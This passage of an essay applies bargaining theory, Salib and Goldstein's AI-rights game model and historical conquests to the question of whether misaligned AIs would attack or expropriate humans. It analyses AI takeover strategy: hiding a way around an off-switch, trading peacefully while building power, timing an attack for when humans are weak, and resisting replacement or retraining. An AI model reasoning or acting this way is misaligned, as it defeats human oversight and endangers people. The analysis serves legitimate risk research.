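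Something other than human strength, such as the precedent that Assadi describes, might make AIs keep their promise. But if humans gave in, AIs would gain 45 units by breaking it, so they would have to lose at least that much from the precedent.

AIs could also compensate humans in instalments while humans can still punish a missed one. If humans' chance of winning fell by five percentage points a year, they would lose 5 units for each year they waited, and AIs could give them goods worth 5 units to make up for it. After nine instalments humans would have received 45 units, and their threat to fight would be worth nothing. But the goods would have to be things that people use up as they receive them, since AIs could later take back land or shares. In nine years, nobody could use up nearly half of everything that civilisation might ever produce. A government that cared mainly about its present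 citizens might accept such a deal, but one that cared about their great-grandchildren would have reason to refuse. If the whole shift in power took a single year, AIs would have to hand over all 45 units in that year.

The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. Letting AIs run the army and the police would be a similar concession, because it would weaken humans' position in every later negotiation.

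### Which side would strike first

In the example, humans gain by starting the war, while AIs can raise the value of fighting to them from 25 to 80 by waiting. A human attack might not look much like a war, since a government could order companies to turn off their largest data centres. But AIs that expected the order would have a reason to act first, even though they would have preferred to wait.

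Fearon compares this kind of standoff to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other enough to turn his back.

Humans might also attack one another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one of them builds superintelligence. The declining side would be a country that expected a rival to build superintelligence first.

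Even if AIs as a group are gaining power, a particular AI may not last long enough to benefit. Companies regularly replace old models with new ones, and a model that expects to be gone in a year won't benefit from AIs being stronger in ten. Suppose that, as in the example, a model would get 25 units from fighting now and 80 if it survived with its goals unchanged until humans were weak, but nothing if its developer replaced it first. It does better by waiting only if its chance of surviving that long with its goals unchanged is above 25/80, or about 31 per cent. If it expected its successors to share its goals, it could count their gains as its own and would have much less reason to hurry.

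Hidden strength could start a war between AIs and humans, just as it can lead AIs to fight one another. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Fearon writes, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, so they refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about even if it attacked immediately, but telling the Russians about the plan might have ruined it. An AI that had found a way around its off-switch would have the same difficulty. If it revealed this to get better terms, engineers would repair the switch, but if it kept quiet, humans might keep making demands they would have dropped had they known how strong it was.

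### The game under present law

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think that legal rights for AIs could prevent much of this conflict. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they consider misaligned AIs that can plan around what humans will do and are strong enough to have some chance against them, but not to be sure of winning.

Under present law, the company that made such an AI owns it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company would prefer an overlap of 80 per cent, so it has a strong incentive to retrain or replace the AI. If the AI resists, the police and perhaps the army will take the company's side. The company benefits from the better model, but the AI could retaliate against anyone who might help the company.

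Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. Attacks by humans include shutting AIs down or retraining them.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans ignore AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. The numbers are made up, and only their order matters. Salib and Goldstein also expect any attack to be as severe as possible, because an AI that killed only the executive who wanted to shut it down would then have to deal with everyone else.

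Threatening to punish such an AI would achieve little, since it already expects humans to shut it down. A law against deleting AIs could help if companies were still free to make them work. In Salib and Goldstein's version, an AI that obeys gets 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 it would get from a fight, and humans get 3,500. But this peace is fragile: if a successful attack on a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give AIs more than 1,000 to keep them obedient, leaving less than 3,000 for themselves. Humans would then do better to leave the AIs alone, and in this game, AIs that humans leave alone gain by attacking. The law would also burden humans for as long as it lasted, so AIs would have reason to expect them to repeal it.

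### How trade changes the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages it. Humans and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because the winner of a war could destroy the courts that would enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine for a company in return for computing time.

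Suppose each trade is worth 3 units to each side, and a successful attack is worth 5,000 units to the attacker but ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001 units, so a side that expects to make at least that many trades does better by not attacking.

This calculation ignores the fact that an AI might prefer gains now to gains later. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for this would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but it can do more than that. If an AI values tomorrow's gain at a fraction δ of today's, trading for ever is worth

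3 / (1 − δ),

which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade once a day, an AI that discounts the future by more than about 20 per cent a year would do better by attacking, however long the trade could last. A more patient AI would keep trading, and so might an impatient one if the trades became more valuable over time.

Each side also has to trust the other. Even when trade is worth more than an attack, an AI that expects humans to attack does better by attacking too. Let V be the total value of trade to the AI. It gains by trading if its estimate of the chance that humans will also trade is above

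1,000 / (V − 4,000).

If V is 6,000, humans have to seem more likely than not to keep the peace, but a chance of one in six is enough if V is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, while humans could still force AIs to work for nothing. Humans would lose something by giving up that advantage, so AIs would have more reason to believe that humans meant to keep the peace.

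On AXRP, Filan suggested to Salib that a reputation for fair dealing might serve much of the purpose of contracts. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot in today's economy, but thought that on its own it works best in small communities where the same people deal with one another repeatedly. He also pointed out that if an AI had a digital wallet today, the company that owned the AI could legally empty it.

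Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes human groups less violent. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, though, each group still had something the other might want.

### When AIs want nothing more from humans

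Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs would again do best by seizing human resources if humans had nothing to offer. AIs might buy land and minerals from people, but that would keep the peace only until they had bought what they wanted. Lasting peace therefore depends on AIs still having reason to pay for human work. AIs that did every job better might still hire people if computer chips were scarce, since people don't need advanced chips to live. But if energy were scarce, AIs would do better to take the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark".

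Fearon says that repeated encounters can't keep the peace between gunslingers, because there are no more encounters after a successful shot in the back. Salib and Goldstein's humans and AIs can keep the peace because trade makes each side worth more to the other alive. Without trade, they would be back in the gunslingers' position, and by then humans might have very little power to attack.

Conflict could start before trade ends. Salib and Goldstein's result requires that nobody knows in advance which trade will be the last. If both sides knew that human work would become worthless in 2060, humans would expect an attack then and have reason to strike in 2059, which would give AIs a reason to strike in 2058. In reality the date would be uncertain and people would disagree about it, but a string of reports that AIs were about to replace the last human workers could still make both sides more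 nervous.

### Whether AIs would wait

Barnett expects AIs to grow richer every year by selling their work. An AI in that position has a good reason not to risk everything in a war, and may still have that reason when it no longer needs human workers. If AIs owned 99 per cent of everything, a war could add only about 1 per cent to what they had. So they might put off an attack while humans were dangerous, and later find that there was too little left to take. Salib and Goldstein add that AIs of middling strength would attack if they had no rights, so granting them rights would at worst delay the conflict.

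But an AI planning a takeover would also wait. Salib and Goldstein describe how an AI could trade peacefully, spend its earnings on making itself more powerful, and attack when humans have no hope of winning. If it attacked earlier, humans might win and learn not to build such AIs. Delay also gives an attacker time to plan, as long as it can still strike first.

Their model makes this strategy look worse than it is. An AI that attacks ends up with 5,000 units in total, however long it has traded, so it can't add what it takes to what it has earned. A real AI might be able to keep both. If it traded for 1,000 days and then attacked, it would gain 3,000 from trade and 5,000 from the attack, compared with only 5,000 if it attacked on the first day. An AI that didn't mind waiting would then have reason to postpone the attack for as long as trade still brought it anything, unless it feared that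 humans would strike first.

AIs that could wait would therefore be most dangerous fairly late, when humans could no longer retaliate but still owned a lot. In the earlier illustration, the best time to attack was when humans held about 18 per cent of everything. An AI facing replacement would be most dangerous much earlier. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose could remove that AI's reason to hurry by letting it keep its savings and go on pursuing its goals, but they would also help a patient AI become strong.

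Years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that an AI was honest. Suppose an honest AI never attacks, while an AI planning a takeover has a 1 per cent chance each year of attacking early. After ten peaceful years, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would put the chance that the AI was honest at only about 53 per cent.

Fearon argues that a signal reveals a state's intentions only if a state with different intentions might not want to send it. An AI that agreed not to buy weapons, kept a record of how it used its computers and gave regulators copies of its weights would make a takeover harder for itself. Salib and Goldstein would make these steps legal duties. Because a breach might do no immediate harm, they would base the penalty on how much the breach helped the AI gain power. But an AI could pass every inspection, be honest about having no plan to attack, and still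 find an attack worthwhile once humans were weak.

Humans could instead try to keep war harmful to AIs even after losing most of their strength. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch that works only some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Losing those chips might hurt AIs badly but people only modestly. In the example with 100 units, AIs that had promised humans 45 would keep the promise if breaking it meant a war that did them more than 40 units of damage instead of 15. But humans would have to keep control of the system after AIs had taken over the army and the police, and AIs could use the peaceful years to look for a way to disable it.

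## How powerful groups have treated weak ones

Assadi claims that conquerors seldom killed everyone or took everything, and that those who did usually acted out of hatred or bad judgement, since they would have gained more by taking less. People who worry about AI sometimes compare humans to the Aztecs, whom the Spanish conquered within about two years of landing in Mexico, but he thinks they draw the wrong lesson. If he is right, an AI that pursued its goals sensibly would have little reason to take everything humans owned, even when it easily could.

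The table compares five of Assadi's cases with the Amish, a religious community in North America whose members refuse military service and mostly stay out of politics. The sizes are rough.

| Group | Size | Influence | Holdings | Shared legal system | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians, 1803–1835 | A few thousand | None in the colony, though they could raid farms | Hunting grounds across the island | In name only | Violence, disease and exile killed nearly all of them |
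| Cherokee, 1830s | About 16,000 in the East | No vote, but treaties and lawyers | Farmland in several states | In part | The US army drove most of them west |
| Aztec nobles after 1521 | A small elite | Local authority that Spain needed | Land and tribute | Yes, after the conquest | Some kept estates and gained Spanish titles |
| Indian princes, 1858–1947 | Over 500 rulers | Troops and loyal subjects | States covering about two fifths of India | Treaties with Britain | Most kept their thrones until independence |
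| Northern Chinese, 1230s | Millions | Little, apart from the taxes they could pay | Farmland | No | War and famine killed huge numbers, and the Mongols taxed the rest |
| Amish today | About 400,000 | Little, since few vote | Farms and small businesses | Yes | The law protects their property and excuses them from some duties |

### Conquered people who were still useful

Assadi said on AXRP that the Spanish turned Aztec royals into Spanish nobles because keeping rulers whom people already recognised made Mexico easier to run. Hernán Cortés, who led the conquest, granted the emperor Moctezuma's daughter Isabel the town of Tacuba and the tribute its people paid. The city of Tlaxcala also kept lands, but it had sent thousands of soldiers to help Cortés besiege the Aztec capital. Cortés hanged the last Aztec emperor, Cuauhtémoc, in 1525 on suspicion of plotting a revolt. Ordinary people owed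 the conquerors tribute and labour, and most of them died in epidemics.

Britain ruled much of India through existing princes too. Assadi points out that the royal family of Hyderabad lost its state only in 1948, after the British had left. But Britain had shown princes less respect in the decade before 1857, when it annexed several states whose rulers died without a natural heir, and then the rich kingdom of Awadh. When much of its Indian army rebelled in 1857, most princes stayed loyal or neutral. Britain saw how much it needed them, and in 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect their rights.

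India's new constitution promised the former princely rulers yearly payments in return for joining the country. Parliament abolished these payments in 1971, when the princes had become rentiers with little power. This did not lead to a collapse like the one under War Communism. However, the same government was also nationalising banks and coal mines, so other owners had reason to fear too. Mexico, by contrast, was still paying pensions to some of Moctezuma's descendants in the early 1930s, a century after independence, although the family had long been of no use to anyone in government.

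Northern China is the most alarming of these cases. Assadi writes that the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn the whole area into pasture, until the nobleman Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax people instead. Assadi gets some details wrong. Yelü Chucai was a Khitan who had served the dynasty the Mongols were overthrowing. The story comes from Chinese accounts of his life, not from *The Secret History of the Mongols*, and their writers had reason to flatter him. In those accounts, a courtier told the khan that the Chinese were of no use and that their land would make good grazing. Yelü Chucai replied that they could supply 500,000 ounces of silver a year, along with silk and grain. The khan let him try, and the taxes came in.

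If the story is true, the Mongols behaved like Olson's settled bandit. The courtier wanted to kill people who were already defeated because he wanted their land. Yelü Chucai could save them only because they produced something, and he could not have made the same argument for people who produced nothing.

Daniel Filan objected on the AXRP podcast that conquerors often enslaved people even when they didn't take everything, citing the Romans. Assadi doubted this was typical, since the Romans surely didn't enslave everyone in Gaul. Slavery is also a poor guide to how AIs would treat humans who produce nothing, because slave owners wanted people who could work.

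### Tasmania, where the settlers needed nobody

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which total expropriation made sense for those who carried it out. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies, perhaps including the ability to make fire, though he notes this is disputed. He says the Tasmanians had no authorities Europeans could negotiate with, and that the war between them was a series of separate killings.

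George Arthur, governor of the British colony in Tasmania, declared martial law in 1828. In 1830 he sent more than 2,000 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the island in a long line to drive Aboriginal Tasmanians out of the settled districts. He also negotiated through George Augustus Robinson, who persuaded most of the survivors to leave for Flinders Island, where most of them died. Tasmanians of Aboriginal descent still live in the state.

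So the settlers had people to negotiate with, but little reason to offer them good terms, because they wanted the grassland for sheep and already had convicts to do the work. The Tasmanians held nearly the whole island but had almost no power, so in the earlier formula the resource gain was large and almost nothing offset it.

Assadi argues that humans would be safer than the Tasmanians were, because the Tasmanians faced an enormous gap in technology and had never shared a property system with the Europeans. Filan pointed out that the gap between humans and AIs will presumably become just as large. Assadi agreed, but expects humans and AIs to have shared a property system for a long time by then. His case therefore depends mostly on how well shared law protects people who have become weak.

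### The Cherokee and the Amish

The Cherokee living east of the Mississippi made up about 0.1 per cent of the United States population in the 1830s, about the same as the Amish today, so population share can't explain the two groups' very different fates.

Assadi contrasts Thomas Jefferson's policy towards Native Americans with Andrew Jackson's. Jefferson, president from 1801 to 1809, wanted them to take up modern farming. They would then need perhaps a tenth of their land, and the United States could get the rest in exchange for ploughs and training, which Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". Assadi says this was working with the Cherokee until Jackson, who became president in 1829, abandoned it out of racism and because the government couldn't keep white settlers off Cherokee land.

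Assadi says he is no expert on this history, and his contrast is too sharp. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would acquire the Native American land inside the state as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. In 1803 Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay off the debts. The farming policy was also flawed, because the farms, written constitution and newspaper that the Cherokee had by the late 1820s gave them more reason to refuse to sell.

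The Cherokee also had some legal protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling and gave Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without authority from their government, signed a treaty giving up the land. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of those who remained. A common estimate is that about 4,000 people died.

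Tens of thousands of Georgians entered the lottery for Cherokee land, though by Assadi's argument from precedent, other landowners should have been alarmed. The Georgians could see that the state was taking land from the Cherokee and had no plans to take it from people like them. Courts and treaties had included the Cherokee in part of the American legal system, but the Cherokee had no votes and too few soldiers, so they depended on others to enforce its promises.

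In 1961 US tax officials seized three horses from an Amish farmer who refused on religious grounds to pay into Social Security, the federal pension program. After a public outcry, Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from the program in 1965. In 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade.

The Amish owe this treatment partly to sympathy, which the Cherokee had too little of. But the Amish also hold land under the same kind of deed as their neighbours, so anyone who wants an Amish farm can make an offer for it. Georgia's settlers couldn't buy Cherokee farms, because the Cherokee nation held the land in common and forbade sales to outsiders. The Amish also work and trade, so they can pay their property taxes, but rising land prices in Pennsylvania have pushed many of them out of farming or into cheaper states. Their experience supports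 the idea that shared law can protect a small and peaceful group from robbery, but it is weak evidence about people who have no work.

### Rational for whom

Assadi argues that removal was a mistake even in selfish terms. Other tribes saw what had happened to the Cherokee and had less reason to trust American promises, so later wars were longer and bloodier. He adds that groups with no hope of winning can still do a lot of damage, as insurgents often have. The Seminole of Florida, who numbered only a few thousand, resisted their own removal for seven years, in a war that cost the United States at least $30 million by most estimates.

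Indian removal opened roughly 25 million acres in the South to white settlers. At the government's minimum price of $1.25 an acre, the land was worth about $31 million, so a single war could have cost the government as much as it gained. But planters made far more than $1.25 an acre from good cotton land, while taxpayers across the country paid for the army.

Suppose a land grab gives 1,000 settlers $1,000 each but costs the country $2 million, for a net loss of $1 million. If 13 million people share the cost equally, each settler pays about 15 cents and gains $1,000. An AI could likewise gain by robbing humans even if AIs as a group lost. Assadi thinks AIs might police one another to prevent this, and he says the United States should have policed its settlers in the same way. The government had the power to try, but many of its voters wanted the land.

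A second difficulty for Assadi is that a rational policy might leave the weaker group very little. He said on AXRP that Jefferson's plan was economically rational, though he didn't claim it was just. By Assadi's own figures, the plan would have taken about nine tenths of the Native Americans' land. The remaining tenth would be enough to live on only because they would have farmed it. An AI that applied the same reasoning to people who produced nothing would have less reason to leave them even that much.

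Assadi's claim that *total* expropriation was rarely rational may well be true, but partly because conquered people were usually worth keeping. The claim is also hard to test with famous examples. Aztec nobles and Indian princes are easy to find in the records because they survived as wealthy families. Small bands who lost everything left fewer records, so counting well-known cases will probably underestimate how often total expropriation happened.

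### What the data on mass killings suggest

Assadi says most wars of extermination come from irrational ideology, as in the Holocaust, or from forces that people built to deter enemies and then used to keep their threats believable. He puts some tribal warfare in the second group and, on one scholar's account, the Rwandan genocide. *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2016) instead describes mass killings as planned acts by groups in power and offers a strategic explanation that fits the history of the previous fifty years.

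In the model from the 2015 article *Strategic Mass Killings*, rules that restrict how rulers can divide income from natural resources add to the danger of mass killing. In a simplified example, a country of 10 million people earns $10 billion a year from oil and must pay everyone an equal share of $1,000. The ruling group has 8 million members and receives $8 billion. If the other 2 million people were dead, it would receive the full $10 billion.

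It would also lose whatever it gains from the minority's work, for instance through taxes and trade. If that is worth $1,500 a year per person, the killers gain $2 billion and lose $3 billion. If it is worth $500, they lose only $1 billion and come out $1 billion ahead, before counting the cost of the killing itself. In general, let R be the resource income, N the whole population and b what the rulers gain each year from one member of the minority. Killing is then profitable, apart from the cost of carrying it out, if

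R / N > b.

The minority's size cancels out of this condition. A smaller group offers killers a smaller total gain, but each member is still worth more to them dead than alive if b is low enough. For people who produce nothing and own nothing else of use, b is zero. As in the earlier illustration, small size would then protect them only if the killers also faced some loss that did not depend on the group's size.

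A promise to share oil money equally gives the rulers a motive to kill the people it benefits if those people can't defend themselves. If the rulers could keep all the money, they would gain no oil income by killing anyone. A law that paid every human an equal share of the income from the world's computers could have a similar effect on AIs. AIs that could repeal the law would have an easier way to save the money, but people who lived on those payments would still lose their income.

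Esteban and colleagues found evidence that natural resources play a role in mass killings. This suggests that killers respond to material incentives and that not every massacre is madness.

Polarisation, another risk factor in the model, depends on the relative sizes of the groups. For a country with two groups, a common measure of it is 4s(1 − s), where s is one group's share of the population. It equals 1 when the groups are the same size, 0.36 when one has a tenth of the people and 0.04 when it has a hundredth. The link between polarisation and risk fits Barnett's view that people have most reason to attack rivals who could threaten them. But the measure describes whole countries, and a country with low polarisation can still contain a small group in great danger, as Germany did in 1933, when Jews made up less than 1 per cent of its population.

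### Whether larger minorities provoke more hostility

In 1967 the American sociologist Hubert Blalock proposed that majorities discriminate more against larger minorities, because a larger minority competes for more jobs and houses and might also win political power. He expected the effect of competition to be strong at first and then level off, so that growth from 2 to 4 per cent of the population would matter more than growth from 32 to 34. He expected the reverse for political power, because a minority of 2 per cent can't win elections, but one of 34 per cent might with a few allies.

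The evidence is mixed on whether majorities are more hostile to larger minorities. Many studies of the American South found that white people supported segregation more strongly where Black people made up more of the population. Findings on lynching depend on the period and on how researchers measure the risk. In Europe, some studies find more hostility where there are more immigrants, and others find no such link. People's estimates of the number of immigrants often predict hostility better than the true number does. Larger minorities also have more contact with the majority, which can reduce prejudice.

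Blalock's idea partly supports Barnett, because it suggests that some hostility fades when a group stops being a threat. But neglect can also cause harm. Between 1890 and 1908, Southern states took the vote from most of their Black citizens. Lynchings had peaked in the early 1890s, before most of these laws, and became less common over the following decades, though for several reasons. Officials who no longer needed Black votes gave Black schools a much smaller share of public money. Black Southerners were still a large part of the population, and white employers still wanted their work, but their loss of influence led to more neglect, even if it may also have somewhat reduced the violence against them.

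### Animals

Wild animals can influence people only through those who care about them. People who doubt that AIs will trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* that people would like to. Ants could chase pests off crops or carry glue into cracks, and nobody can get these services by killing ants and taking their food. A million ants eat about two kilograms a day, so Grace guesses that a colony would work for about $5 worth of sugar. She thinks it could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for that price, compared with about $35 for an hour of human cleaning.

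In Grace's view, people don't make deals with ants because they can't explain the terms to them, and ants may not be able to remember or keep a promise. Even a simple offer, such as honey in the garden if the ants leave the house at once, would help both sides. AIs will be able to talk to humans, so they could make such offers. Grace accepts that the comparison is less favourable to humans in another way, because ants can do things that people can't, while AIs may eventually do everything that humans can.

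Some of Grace's critics replied that people can tell a dog what they want and reward it for obeying, but they don't pay it a wage. They own the dog, and if it doesn't suit them they breed another kind. Others said that people would hire ants only until someone built a machine that did the work for less. Grace's argument is a good reply to the claim that a powerful party never trades with a weak one, but it doesn't show that the trade would last.

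A weak group can gain no more from negotiating than the stronger side would lose without a deal. Suppose a developer wants to build a car park on land worth $100,000, and an ant nest is in the way. He can poison the ants for $10. If the ants could talk, they could offer to move, but he would pay them no more than $10 to do it. They could get close to $100,000 only if they had a legal title to the land that he had to respect.

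Wild land animals have declined mainly because of habitat loss, while livestock now outweigh wild mammals by more than ten to one. Cows and pigs are numerous because they are useful to people, but most live short lives in conditions that few people would want for themselves.

Optimists about AI point to species that coexist despite unequal power. Ethiopian wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and leave the young alone, apparently because rodents are easier to catch there. People protect bees because they pollinate crops, swim away from jellyfish rather than exterminate them, and ignore most plankton. The optimists conclude that AIs would probably cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them. They add that more capable AIs needn't be more inclined to kill, because greater ability makes it easier to avoid a nuisance as well as to destroy it.

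The last point is fair if humans are only a nuisance, but new abilities can give people new uses for land. When people learned to drain marshes and farm them, marsh birds lost their homes although nobody had become more hostile to them. Bees are safe while they are useful, and jellyfish and plankton live where hardly anyone wants to build. Most species live where people have little use for the space, so peaceful relationships with them are weak evidence of how people treat species that live on land they want. Humans live on farmland, beside rivers and near power stations, all of which AIs might want.

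### What carries over to AIs

Conquerors and their victims were all human, and some of the conquerors' own people objected. Spanish priests protested against the treatment of Native Americans, and the law that authorised Jackson's removals passed the House of Representatives by only a few votes. Sympathy has sometimes been enough to protect a group whose members had nothing else to offer. AIs might have some sympathy, since they learn from human writing. Assadi says most leading models seem to have values closer to his own than the average person does. But an AI without sympathy would lack a restraint that was present, at least weakly, in every human case in the table.

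Most of these groups could also work, pay taxes, fight or help to govern. The Spanish and the British kept local rulers for their authority, and the Mongols kept farmers for their grain. The Tasmanians' position was closer to that of humans in a fully automated economy, because the settlers had convict workers and no use for them. Because of both differences, humans should expect worse treatment than the historical record suggests if AIs are indifferent to them and need nothing from them.

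Ideology has the opposite effect. The Nazis murdered people whose work they could have used, even while Germany was short of labour. An AI that harmed people only to further its other goals would not do that. Assadi is right to exclude such cases, but it is hard to exclude all the harm done by people with hateful beliefs. Racism helps explain why Georgia took Cherokee land and left white farms alone, but the settlers also wanted cotton fields and gold. AIs could want land just as much without despising anyone, and a law that distinguished AIs from humans could single out humans as the victims, as racism singled out the Cherokee.

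Assadi expects expropriation to be most likely if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs meets humans suddenly, as the British met the Tasmanians. If many kinds of AI instead develop slowly inside companies and countries that include people, he expects something more like ordinary commerce. The Amish fit his prediction, but the Cherokee fit it less well because they had dealt with the United States through treaties for half a century before it removed them. However, the Cherokee had remained a separate nation, and humans who owned shares in the same companies as AIs might be better protected in that respect.

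Unlike most of the weak groups in the table, humans would also once have been in charge. Assadi warns that slaves who revolted sometimes massacred free people indiscriminately. In 1804 Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who had led Haiti to independence, ordered the killing of the remaining French. The motives included revenge and fear that they would help France return and restore slavery, although by then they were few and had lost control of the country. An AI that felt no resentment could still fear humans if it thought they might regain the power to switch it off.
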